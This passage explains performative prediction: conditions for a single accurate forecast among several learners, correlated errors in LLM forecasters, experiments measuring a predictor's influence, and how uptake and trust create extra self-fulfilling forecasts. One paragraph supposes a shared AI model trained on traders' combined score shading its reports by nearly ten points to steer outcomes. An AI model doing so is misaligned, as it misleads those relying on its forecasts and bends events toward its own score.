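The constants mean the same as before, except that εᵢ now measures how far learner i's data move when the whole set of models changes, and γ applies to all learners. With one learner, the condition is the same as the earlier one. If each learner's loss depends only on its own model and data, each learner's own curvature can replace γ.

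For the ten newspapers, this number is also 1.2. The two conditions differ when influence is uneven. Mahrous and Di Pietro illustrate this with k learners in a ring, each influencing only the next, with strength c. Every retraining passes a difference to the next learner, multiplied by c, so the spectral radius is c. The single number is c√k, because it is the square root of the sum of all k squared influences, as if they could all reinforce one another at the same time.

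| Learners in the ring | Spectral radius when c = 0.5 | Single number when c = 0.5 | Largest c the single number allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | just below 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.58 | about 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 5 | just below 0.1 |

The matrix condition allows any c below 1, however many learners there are. With squared-error loss and outcomes that respond linearly without noise, the spectral radius is never larger than the single number, so the matrix condition is at least as good. Outside that setting, Narang and colleagues' condition still has advantages. It allows a learner's loss to depend directly on other learners' models, and it covers models with limits on their parameters, while Mahrous and Di Pietro assume that parameters can take any value. Their proof still works for probability forecasts with squared-error loss, because the best response is itself a probability.

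### What happens above the threshold

Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that successful learning cannot be guaranteed in general when the spectral radius is above 1. For every spectral radius 1 + ε, with ε between 0 and 1, they construct a system that could be in either of two environments. The learners know everything about the system except which environment they are in, and must infer this from noisy observations.

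Each environment has exactly one stable set of models, but the two sets lie in opposite directions, at distances from zero proportional to 1/ε. The noise is strong enough that learners can't reliably tell the environments apart for about 1/(2ε) rounds, or 50 rounds if the spectral radius is 1.01. Until then, their expected excess loss, averaged over the two environments, grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever method they use. The theorem is about learners who see only their own observations, but the proof that the environments are hard to distinguish also covers a learner who sees everyone's, so sharing data would not solve the problem.

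Each environment in this result has only one equilibrium, and the learners lose because they don't know which environment they are in. The result therefore doesn't show that strong joint influence produces several equilibria. Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge that it also doesn't show that every system above the threshold is hard to learn. To find out whether a particular system has several stable sets of models, we need to know how outcomes actually respond to the predictions, as with the ten newspapers.

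Learners above the threshold can still reach a stable mixture. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends its result on no-regret algorithms to several learners, such as navigation apps that jointly affect commute times. As with a single learner, there can be more than one stable mixture.

### Why forecasts move together

The ten newspapers have three accurate common forecasts whether or not their forecasts usually move together. But if one newspaper changes its forecast, the effect on the outcome depends on how the others change theirs. If the other nine forecasts move by an average of r points when the first one moves by one point, the outcome moves by 0.12(1 + 9r) points.

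| Movement of the other nine forecasts, r | Movement of the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.2 |

Forecasts can move together because forecasters use the same model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded in a simulated market. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, so by the paper's formula the ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies barely changed this figure. The correlation between models from different families was lower, at 0.40. Training on preferences between responses raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model. However, the questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may encourage shared errors, and none concerned future events.

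Overlapping training data may explain why models from different developers also make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. In one data set, averaging the estimates of 15 models did not reduce their bias, while independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of almost four. Switching to another developer's model may therefore do little to make forecasts independent.

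The evidence on real events is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. But it measures each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, the errors would correlate even if the forecasts were unrelated. If half the events happened, two forecasters who picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have an error correlation of 0.75. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

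*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the forecasts themselves. On 113 Metaculus questions, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model fine-tuned for forecasting differed more. Some of the similarity may come from the research process, which all five models shared. Several models may also agree simply because they are right, but their forecasts would still influence the outcome jointly.

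Forecasters may also copy one another. If nine newspapers each respond to a change in the tenth's forecast by moving their own half as far, the tenth's influence rises from 0.12 to 0.66. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models traders who give some weight to the market price when they update their estimates. This helps them correct errors when the price is close to the truth, but it also strengthens the feedback from the price to their estimates.

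Spiro looked for signs that people had copied AI forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Metaculus forecasts moved towards the AI forecasts, but Spiro found no significant effect after accounting for movement towards the actual outcomes. That result is weak evidence against copying, because the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The study also used models from around 2025, which nobody could have consulted in early 2023.

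Even forecasters who don't share a model or copy each other have a reason to follow the others. If nine newspapers publish 0.7, the tenth is accurate only if it publishes about 0.745. Gemini-3-Flash faced a similar incentive among the trend-following models.

### Small traders and the market price

In a prediction market, many small traders can each have a reason to report honestly even if several prices would be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market whose price is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by each trader's share of the capital. The price influences the event, and each trader's reward is set by a proper scoring rule.

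Traders may shade their reports, meaning that they report something other than what they believe, in order to make the event more predictable. With squared-error scoring, a trader who has a share w of the capital and chooses the best report p, given the other traders' reports, satisfies

p − f = w × s × (p − 0.5)

where f is the true probability at the market price and s is the slope of the response to that price. If s is 1.2 and the trader reports 0.9, the difference is about half a percentage point with 1 percent of the capital, but almost ten points with 20 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar bound for other scoring rules and for events with more than two outcomes. They also show that if every trader is small enough, the price at any equilibrium is close to the probability it produces.

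Neither result requires the price to have only one accurate value. Suppose a thousand equal traders forecast the bank run from the first section, whose probability responds to the market price as it did to the newspaper's forecast. If all but one report about 0.1, the remaining trader's best report is also about 0.1, and the same is true at 0.6 and 0.9. The market therefore has an equilibrium within a tenth of a percentage point of each of these values. No single trader's influence exceeds about 0.0012, but their joint influence can reach 1.245 if they all move together.

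*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) finds a similar pattern among firms that share a population equally and have the same loss function. As the number of firms grows, each has less to gain from steering people, and an equilibrium in which all firms use the same model approaches a stable point of the system that a monopoly would face. If the firms collude, their power adds up, and they can steer people as a monopoly would.

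The same could happen without an agreement if many traders use one AI model. If its developer trained it to maximise the traders' combined score, the model would have the same incentive as a single trader with all their capital. If the traders together held 20 percent of the capital, the model would have an incentive to shift a report of 0.9 by almost ten percentage points, even if each trader's share was tiny.

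## Measuring a predictor's influence from data

In the laboratory markets, the researchers set the slope of the response map themselves, but a newspaper or a map service has to estimate its own. Even a long record of forecasts and outcomes may not be enough for that estimate.

### Why a track record is not enough

Suppose a newspaper forecasts petrol shortages on many holiday weekends, and every forecast is accurate after drivers have reacted. If the newspaper forecasts a risk of p, the true risk is f(p) = b + sp, where the baseline b varies between weekends and s is the forecast's influence. The table shows three values of s that would all produce the same record.

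| Published forecast | Observed frequency | Baseline if s = 0 | Baseline if s = 0.5 | Baseline if s = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The newspaper sees only the first two columns and never a baseline, because it published a forecast every time. A researcher who plotted outcomes against forecasts would get a slope of 1 in all three cases, but that slope measures the newspaper's accuracy, not its influence.

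Perdomo makes the same point about statistical tests in general. A forecaster can influence outcomes and still pass every test in a chosen set, because the outcomes look like random draws from the forecast probabilities. An observer could easily conclude that the forecaster is very good at predicting and has no influence.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe how doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because a model gives a patient a high chance of dying. If the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. Wrong predictions are also hard to interpret. A hospital may respond to a high predicted risk of readmission by arranging follow-up care that keeps the patient well. The prediction then looks wrong, just as it would if the model had overestimated the risk and influenced nobody.

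More detailed records often don't help either. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) considers records of each person's features, prediction and outcome. If the prediction is a fixed function of the features, it changes only when they do. Suppose a lender's predicted default risk p always equals an applicant's debt score x, and the default rate also equals x. The debts may account for all of the default rate, or the debts and the prediction may each account for half, since x and 0.5x + 0.5p are equal when p = x.

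### Variation that the events did not cause

To measure influence, we need forecasts that differ for reasons unrelated to the events. One way is to publish forecasts for a random half of the weekends and withhold the rest. This shows the effect of publishing, but to turn that effect into a slope, we also need to know what people would have expected without the forecast. If drivers already put the risk at 0.4, publishing 0.4 may change nothing, even though many of them would have gone to the petrol station if the published forecast had been 0.6.

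The newspaper can measure the slope more directly by making small random changes to its forecast. It works out the forecast as usual, then tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 0.05. If shortages follow 37.5 percent of forecasts of 0.35 and 42.5 percent of forecasts of 0.45, the slope is (0.425 − 0.375)/(0.45 − 0.35) = 0.5. Each published forecast differs from the actual frequency of shortages by only 2.5 percentage points.

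Rounding can provide a natural experiment. If a service rounds its estimates to the nearest 0.1, events with estimates of 0.449 and 0.451 are almost identical, but readers see 0.4 for one and 0.5 for the other. If the frequency of the event jumps at 0.45, that is evidence that readers are reacting to the forecast. Replacing a forecasting model can also provide a natural experiment, as long as the events haven't changed too.

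Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that records can reveal a predictor's influence in three situations: when predictions are random, when they are discrete, and when the model is more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes. In the third case, some predictions vary in ways that the features' direct effect cannot explain. This case seems the weakest because it relies on an assumption about a relationship that nobody has observed. All three require the organisation to have recorded its predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that researchers applied this approach to the Wisconsin system that warns schools about students likely to drop out. If such a system works, its warnings should reduce dropout.

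An experiment must also vary the forecast between outcomes, not just between people who face the same outcome. Suppose a map app tells half its users that the chance of a jam is 0.4 and the other half that it is 0.5. Comparing the two groups shows how the forecast affects their choice of route, but both groups face the same jam. To measure the forecast's influence on jams, the app has to show everyone the same forecast for a given road and day, and vary it across days or roads. If the roads are close together, drivers who avoid one may fill another, which would distort the comparison.

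### Why one experiment gives only a lower bound

Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it could cause in people's data by acting differently:

P = sup over actions a of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), zₐ(u))]

Here z(u) is the current data about person u, zₐ(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action a, and dist measures the distance between them. E is the average over chance, and sup is the largest value over all available actions, or the limit the values approach if none is largest. For a video platform, the people could be viewers, the actions could be different recommendation rules, and the distance could be the change in how long someone watches a certain kind of video.

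The effect of any one action is a lower bound on performative power, P. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising, which found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first gained it 0.0048 clicks per display, about 21 percent of the click rate in the second slot. P is therefore at least 0.0048.

Any one comparison also gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L. If raising a forecast from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the true probability by 0.12, L is at least 1.2, so the response map is not a contraction. If the probability rises by only 0.05, L is at least 0.5 but could still be above 1, because the map may be steeper elsewhere. In the earlier bank example, comparing forecasts of 0.1 and 0.2 gives a lower bound of 0.58, although L is 1.245.

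Proving a contraction therefore requires a bound on the slope over the whole range of forecasts. Experiments can provide one if we also know how quickly the slope can change. Suppose ten experiments cover the range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the average slope in every step is between -0.5 and 0.5. If the slope can change by at most 2 per unit of forecast, it can change by at most 0.2 within a step, so L is at most 0.7. The experiments measure only average slopes, so the limit of 2 has to come from knowledge of how people behave.

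### A randomised experiment on search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. A central question was how much a search engine can redirect people by rearranging its results. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this with a browser extension that 85 volunteers installed.

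Each time a volunteer searched on Google, the extension randomly left the results page alone or changed it before it appeared. It could swap two of the top three results, hide shopping boxes and advertisements, or hide them and also swap the first two results. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, and feedback from a test round gave no sign that people noticed them. On Bing, the only change it made was to swap the first two results.

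The extension recorded 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. The researchers discarded clicks from each volunteer's first four days, in case new volunteers behaved differently, and clicks on pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google. Google's first result normally received 43 percent of clicks, but only 24 percent when it appeared one place lower.

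| Change on Google | Share of its clicks the result lost |
|---|---|
| First result moved down one place | 44% |
| First result moved down two places | over 50% |
| Second result moved down one place | 39% |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Shopping box and advertisements added | 44% |
| Both added, and first result moved down one place | 66% |

The last three rows cover the first result on pages where Google normally shows a shopping box, which made up only 3.2 percent of the recorded events.

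Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine's ranking were judged by clicks, the data would therefore support several different rankings, just as the newspaper's record fitted several values of s. But Google's usual first result attracted more clicks in first place than other results did when placed there, so Google's ranking also reflected what people wanted.

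The researchers recruited the volunteers personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not apply to the public. However, the Commission had reported a similar effect in the United Kingdom for a move of two places. The analysis also assumes that changing one page doesn't affect how people respond to later ones.

The extension changed a result's position rather than a published probability, so these effects are not slopes of a response map. Moving the first result down one place lowered its click rate by 19 points. The slope would be 1.9 if that move corresponded to a ten-point fall in the click rate that Google predicted, and about 0.48 if it corresponded to a forty-point fall. The experiment is strong evidence that search engines influence clicks, but we can't determine from it whether their predictions meet the condition for a contraction.

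Influence also depends on who is reading. *CITECHOICE* (2026) swapped the order of results shown to AI search agents. In an exploratory round, a higher position raised citation rates by an estimated 13 to 30 percentage points when the swapped results were at least two places apart. In a separate set of 56 pairs, the effects were close to zero overall. Estimates from human readers may not apply to AI agents, and early estimates from small samples may not hold up.

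### Estimating the slope of retraining

A developer who retrains a model wants to know the slope of the retraining map G, which takes the deployed model to the model that best fits the data the deployed model produces. The earlier limit on this slope, εβ/γ, uses worst-case values. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate the slope itself.

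The developer collects data under the current model and under slightly altered versions, each with one parameter changed by a small amount η. A technique called score matching then uses these data to estimate how the probability of each possible observation changes with the parameters. For a model with one parameter θ, the slope is

G′(θ) = −(change in the average slope of the loss per unit change in θ)/(average curvature of the loss)

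The change in the numerator comes only from the shift in the data, and both quantities are measured at the best fit, G(θ).

If η is very small, random noise hides the difference between versions, but if η is large, the estimate averages over too wide a range. Gao and colleagues prove an error bound that balances these problems when η shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving η takes about 16 times as much data. Each parameter also needs its own altered deployment, which is feasible for a credit score with ten weights but not for a neural network with billions.

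The slope also affects how certain the developer can be about the retrained model, because an error in one round changes the data for the next. With one parameter, the variance of the estimate follows the rule

new variance = G′² × old variance + variance from the new sample

If the slope stays at g, the long-run variance is 1/(1 − g²) times the variance from one sample. With g = 0.57, errors inherited from earlier rounds make the standard error about 1.22 times as large. The target of a confidence interval is the model that unlimited data would have produced in that round. A 95 percent interval that ignores the inherited errors should contain this target only about 89 percent of the time. In a simulated lending market with this slope, such intervals contained the target 88.8 percent of the time, and corrected intervals contained it 94.7 percent of the time.

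Gao and colleagues also tested intervals for the stable point. The table compares a developer who trains once and ignores feedback with one who retrains repeatedly and uses the full correction.

| Setting | Slope near the stable point | Typical error in estimating it | Success of 95% intervals after training once | Success after retraining, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.008 | 0.006 | 82% | 95% |
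| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 0.033 | 4% | 97% |
| Support for students | 0.13 | 0.044 | 80% | 97% |
| Language model routing | 0.07 | 0.011 | 85% | 99% |

In the lending market, predictions affect interest rates, and higher rates drive away safer borrowers. In the student setting, students with low predicted success are more likely to get support. The routing model chooses between a fast and a slow way of answering questions, and learns from whichever of five answers scores best. In the student and routing settings, which have several parameters, the slope is the largest factor by which retraining multiplies a small difference between models.

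The estimates are accurate in these tests, but a real developer would face a harder problem. In the student and routing settings, the researchers knew exactly how predictions turned into actions, so they didn't have to estimate the response from altered deployments. The general method also requires the family of responses the developer fits to include the true one. The slopes are local, and the corrected interval for the stable point assumes the developer already has a value of εβ/γ below 1. The method can therefore measure influence near the deployed model, but it doesn't prove there is only one stable point.

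### How many cases a forecaster needs

Suppose a forecaster randomly publishes either 0.45 or 0.55 for events whose true probability is near 0.5, with n independent cases in each arm of the experiment. The observed frequency in each arm has a variance of about 0.25/n, so the difference between the two has a variance of 0.5/n. Dividing the difference by the gap of 0.1 gives the slope, with a 95 percent margin of error of

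1.96 × √(0.5/n)/0.1

Setting this equal to 0.2 gives n ≈ 4,800. The table shows how the number of cases per arm depends on the margin of error and the gap between the forecasts.

| Gap between forecasts | Margin 0.2 | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4,800 | 19,200 | 76,800 |
| 0.2 | 1,200 | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| 0.4 | 300 | 1,200 | 4,800 |

A margin of error of 0.2 is enough to show that a slope of 0.5 is below 1 on average between the two forecasts. For a slope of 0.95, as in some of the market experiments, the forecaster would need a margin below 0.05. A wider gap between the two forecasts greatly reduces the data needed, but it makes the published forecasts less accurate. If the accurate forecast is 0.5 and the slope is 0.5, publishing 0.3 or 0.7 misses by 10 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for 0.45 or 0.55. A wider gap also averages the slope over a wider range,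 which can hide a part of the range where the slope is steep.

With one road and one forecast each Friday, collecting the 9,600 cases across both arms would take about 185 years. A service that covers 100 roads could finish in under two years if the roads were independent. But if drivers move between roads, the service should put every road in the same arm on a given Friday, and those roads share weather and public events. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the outcomes on any two roads multiplies the required sample by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, so the experiment would take about 11 years.

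### Events that happen only once

Nobody can observe thousands of independent runs on the same bank. Combining data from many banks increases the sample, but requires assuming that their depositors react in similar ways. The alternative is to set an upper bound on the forecast's influence by asking who could act on it and how much they could change the outcome.

Suppose a bank fails if depositors withdraw more than 20 percent of its deposits in a week, and a newspaper's readers hold 5 percent. Even if every reader withdraws, they can decide the outcome only if other depositors withdraw between 15 and 20 percent. If the chance of that is 3 percent, the newspaper's choice of forecast can't change the probability of failure by more than three points. Each accurate forecast equals the probability it produces, so all the accurate forecasts lie within three points of one another. There could still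 be several, because the response map could be steep within that range, but the choice between them would matter little.

This limit fails if other depositors react to the readers' withdrawals, as they probably would in a real run. The forecaster then has to count everyone who might hear about the forecast or see its effects, and the limit may become too loose to be useful.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues apply the search experiment in a similar calculation for a hypothetical shopping site that gets 80 percent of its referrals from Google, 70 percent of them while it is among the top two results. If rearranging the page removes about 53 percent of those clicks on average, Google can redirect about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or 30 percent, of the site's referrals. This is a lower bound, because Google could take other actions with larger effects. To show that only one forecast is accurate, a forecaster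 needs an upper bound, which depends on the strongest reaction people could have rather than the average reaction in an experiment.

For a referendum, such a bound could start from the number of voters who see the forecast. Suppose 10 percent of voters see a forecast of the probability that "yes" will win, and each ten-point rise in the forecast persuades at most two in every thousand of those voters to switch to "yes". The "yes" share of the vote then rises by at most 0.02 percentage points. If uncertainty about the "yes" share follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, each extra point of the vote adds at most about 20 points to the probability of winning. The ten-point rise in the forecast therefore adds at most 0.4 points to the true probability, so the slope is at most 0.04.

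If half the voters see the forecast and one in a hundred of them switches for each ten-point rise in the forecast, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1. The limit also depends on how predictable the vote is. If the standard deviation were half a point instead of two points, the limit would be four times as high, because a small shift in votes would be much more likely to change the result.

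## What changes as more people act on the forecast

An estimate of a forecast's influence applies only to the audience it had at the time. If more people start acting on the forecast, its influence grows, and it may go from having one accurate value to having several.

The uptake, w, is the share of the outcome's causes that responds to the published forecast. For a bank run, it might be the share of deposits whose owners follow the newspaper's forecast. If f is the response map when everyone follows the forecast and b is the baseline, the response map at uptake w is

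f_w(p) = (1 − w)b + w f(p)

When w is 0, only b is accurate, as with the weather, and when w is 1, the map is f. In between, changing the forecast affects only the second term, so every slope of f_w is w times the corresponding slope of f. The slope test requires upward slopes to stay below 1, so it guarantees a single accurate forecast only while w is below 1 divided by the steepest upward slope of f.

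If f itself never rises that steeply, more followers can't create a second accurate forecast. This is true of the road, where a higher forecast always lowers the risk of a jam.

A forecaster can use this to plan ahead without knowing w. If the steepest slope is 0.25 today, uptake would have to quadruple before a second accurate forecast became possible. This estimate assumes that new followers react like existing ones, which may be wrong if the early followers were professional investors and the later ones are anxious savers. The formula also simplifies how reactions combine. A run starts when withdrawals pass some limit, so extra followers might make little difference until they push withdrawals past it.

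### Two banks with different baselines

The steepest slope in the bank example is 1.245 at full uptake, so a single accurate value is guaranteed only up to an uptake of 1/1.245, or about 0.80. Above that, the number of accurate values depends on the baseline.

A forecast is accurate at uptake w if p − b = w(f(p) − b). With a baseline of 0.6, both sides contain the factor p − 0.6, so 0.6 is accurate at every level of uptake. Dividing by that factor gives the condition for any other accurate forecast:

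1/w = 1 − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.9)

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.24, so no other forecast can be accurate until w reaches 1/1.24, or about 0.81. Two more accurate forecasts then appear near 0.5 and move apart as uptake grows.

For a safer bank, with a baseline of 0.1, the condition is

1/w = 1 − 1.5(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Here the right-hand side is at most about 1.034, at p = 0.75, so further accurate forecasts appear only when uptake reaches about 0.967.

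| Uptake | Steepest slope | Accurate forecasts, baseline 0.6 | Accurate forecasts, baseline 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.44, 0.56, 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 0.21, 0.6, 0.79 | 0.1 |
| 0.97 | 1.21 | 0.13, 0.6, 0.87 | 0.1, 0.71, 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.245 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 |

Having more than one accurate forecast can sometimes help. If a bank is in serious trouble, with a baseline of 0.9, lower forecasts also become accurate once uptake reaches about 0.914. At an uptake of 0.95, the newspaper could accurately announce a risk of 0.18 instead of 0.9, and most of the runs would not happen.

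### Why a forecaster may get no warning

Suppose the newspaper has always announced 0.1 for safe banks, while the share of people who act on its forecasts grew from none to all. At every stage, about 10 percent of those banks suffered a run. The record doesn't show that forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 would now also be accurate.

We can see why by asking what happens when a forecaster misjudges uptake. If they choose a forecast p that would be accurate at uptake v, but uptake is really w, the outcome differs from the forecast by

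(w − v)(f(p) − b)

For the safe bank, f(0.1) and b are both 0.1, so this is zero no matter how wrong the forecaster is about uptake. Perdomo gives a more extreme example of how little accuracy can reveal, in which forecasts match the outcome probabilities exactly but explain none of the variation in outcomes.

Measuring influence near the current forecast doesn't help much either. The slope at 0.1 is only 0.4 even at full uptake, and about 0.39 when the new forecasts appear. If the newspaper randomly added or subtracted 0.05, it would estimate a slope of about 0.38 and might conclude it was far from the threshold. To find the steep part of the graph, it would have to announce much higher risks for safe banks. At an uptake of 0.967, announcing 0.5 would raise the true risk from 0.1 to about 0.46, so the experiment would cause many bank runs.

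For the riskier bank, the slope at the accurate forecast of 0.6 does give a warning. It is already 0.98 at an uptake of 0.8, and it passes 1 at an uptake of about 0.816. Above that uptake, 0.6 is still accurate, but repeatedly revising the forecast moves it away from 0.6.

These baselines are also special cases, because each equals one of the accurate forecasts at full uptake. With a baseline of 0.3, the accurate forecast falls gradually as uptake grows, and is about 0.12 when other accurate forecasts appear at an uptake of about 0.953. A forecaster might notice this change, but could easily think the bank was just becoming safer. So a forecaster can sometimes get a warning from accuracy or local influence, but can't count on either.

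### When followers leave

Suppose that everyone follows the newspaper, and that a false rumour has led it to settle on a forecast of 0.9 for a bank with a baseline of 0.1. If some followers leave, the high accurate forecast falls slowly at first, to 0.88 at an uptake of 0.99, 0.84 at 0.98 and 0.79 at 0.97. Below an uptake of about 0.967 it no longer exists, and at 0.96 the highest accurate forecast is 0.1.

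If the newspaper regains its lost followers, it has no reason to return to 0.79, because the 0.1 it now announces is accurate at any uptake. The forecast therefore depends on the history of uptake as well as its current level.

The published forecast may take much longer to fall than the accurate one. If uptake is 0.96 and the newspaper starts at 0.79, repeatedly revising the forecast to match the outcome brings it to 0.74 after 10 revisions, 0.68 after 20, 0.50 after 30 and 0.10 after 40. The early revisions are small because the graph still passes very close to the diagonal near 0.75. For the first 20 revisions or so, each forecast is within one percentage point of the outcome, although the only accurate forecast is far lower.

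### Trust that grows with accuracy

So far this section has not explained why uptake changes. One reason is that people tend to follow forecasters who have been right. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) models people who update their trust in a predictor from its past accuracy, and whose trust determines how much its predictions affect their actions. *Steering the aggregative behavior of noncooperative agents* (2020) describes a regulator who publishes price predictions. Each person's trust lies between 0 and 1, and starts to fall when the prediction misses the actual price by more than that person's tolerance. People with little trust rely on their own estimate of the price.

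We can apply a simple version of this rule to the bank and the road. Suppose uptake rises when a forecast misses by less than ten percentage points, and falls when it misses by more.

If the newspaper announces 0.9 for the safe bank, the true risk is 0.1(1 − w) + 0.9w, so the forecast misses by 0.8(1 − w). The miss shrinks as more people follow the forecast. If uptake is above 0.875, the miss is within the tolerance, so uptake rises and the miss shrinks further. If uptake is below 0.875, the miss is too large, so people stop following the forecast and it becomes even less accurate.

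The sociologist Richard Henshel studied how a predictor's standing interacts with predictions that change their own outcomes. *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* presents this work through his concept of a "prestige loop". In the bank example, such a loop can make a second forecast accurate. At an uptake of 0.9, the only accurate forecast is 0.1. But if the newspaper announces 0.9, it misses by just eight points, so it keeps gaining followers until that forecast is exactly right. A uniqueness test at the current uptake would not rule this out, because the forecast changes the uptake.

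The opposite happens on the road. With a baseline of 0.9 and the same response as before, the risk of a jam at uptake w is 0.9 − 0.5wp, where p is the announced forecast. If the service always announces the baseline, its error is 0.45w, which grows as it gains followers. Uptake settles at about 0.22, where the error equals the tolerance. If the service instead announces the accurate forecast, 0.9/(1 + 0.5w), it can keep gaining followers, and its forecast falls gradually to 0.6 at full uptake.

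### What limits trust

Trust may level off before it reaches the threshold. If the owners of a quarter of the deposits never follow the newspaper, uptake is at most 0.75 and the steepest slope is at most about 0.93, so there is still only one accurate forecast, however good the newspaper's record becomes. People with good private information may also have less reason to follow a public forecast.

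People trust a forecaster less after it makes mistakes, which also limits its influence, but this mainly restrains inaccurate forecasters. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* measures people's welfare separately from accuracy, and points out that training a predictor only for accuracy leaves welfare out. In the bank example, readers who judge the newspaper by its errors would keep trusting it as long as its forecasts were accurate, even if it was causing most of the runs.

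Other readers act to prevent what a forecast describes. If health officials respond to a forecast of a severe epidemic, the epidemic may stay small, and the public may think the forecasters were wrong. Fybish and Susnjak list this loss of trust among the risks of predictions that influence outcomes. A self-consistent forecast, which already accounts for the response, would avoid the error on average. But the public sees only one outcome, so a correct forecast of a 30 percent risk can still look like a false alarm.

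Prevention also directly affects the number of accurate forecasts by making the response map rise less steeply, or fall, which counteracts the feedback that creates extra ones.

### Forecasters who do not know whether people believe them

Palacio-Vera asks whether a forecaster can be right without knowing how far people will believe a public prediction. His model has two kinds of people, whom he calls hermits and trackers. Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers choosing the emptier road. Trackers do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run. The two groups' effects cancel out when they are equally large.

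People in the model also revise their expectations after seeing what happened. Their new expectation is

old expectation + α(outcome − old expectation)

where α is the share of the error they correct. Suppose everyone is a hermit and people expect the number taking a road to be 20 percentage points above its equilibrium. The actual number will then be 20 points below it, an error of 40 points. If they correct three quarters of the error, their next expectation is 10 points below the equilibrium, so they are now closer to it. If they correct the whole error, they overshoot by 20 points and continue to swing back and forth.

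When the group contains enough hermits and people correct only part of each error, the outcome eventually settles at an equilibrium that doesn't depend on their expectations. A forecaster who publicly predicts that equilibrium will be right even if people only partly believe the prediction, and doesn't need to know how much they believe it.

This is a weaker kind of accuracy than self-consistency, because the prediction may be wrong at first and become right only after several rounds. Palacio-Vera notes that the equilibrium must also stay the same long enough for people to reach it. That seems plausible for a road that drivers use every day, but a forecast of a bank run may have only one round.

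With trackers alone, the forecaster's credibility matters much more. Any prediction comes true if everyone believes it, but fails if people only partly believe it. Palacio-Vera gives the example of a forecaster who publicly predicts that 7/8 of a group will cooperate, knowing that the actual share will be half the predicted one. The public prediction is wrong, but the forecaster's private prediction of 7/16 is right.

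The uptake model gives a similar result if the outcome at full uptake equals the forecast. The baseline is then the only accurate forecast at any lower uptake, although the errors of other forecasts become too small for readers to notice as uptake approaches 1.

### How accurate AI forecasters have become

If people trust forecasters for their accuracy, they have growing reason to trust AI forecasters. These are usually compared with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others identified by their unusually good records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, combines several models with repeated searches for recent information.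 It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives scores from the same benchmark. A forecaster who is perfectly confident and makes no mistakes scores 100, while one who always answers 50 percent scores 50.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 |
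| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
| Ordinary person | 62.8 |
| General language models without special tuning | over 61 |

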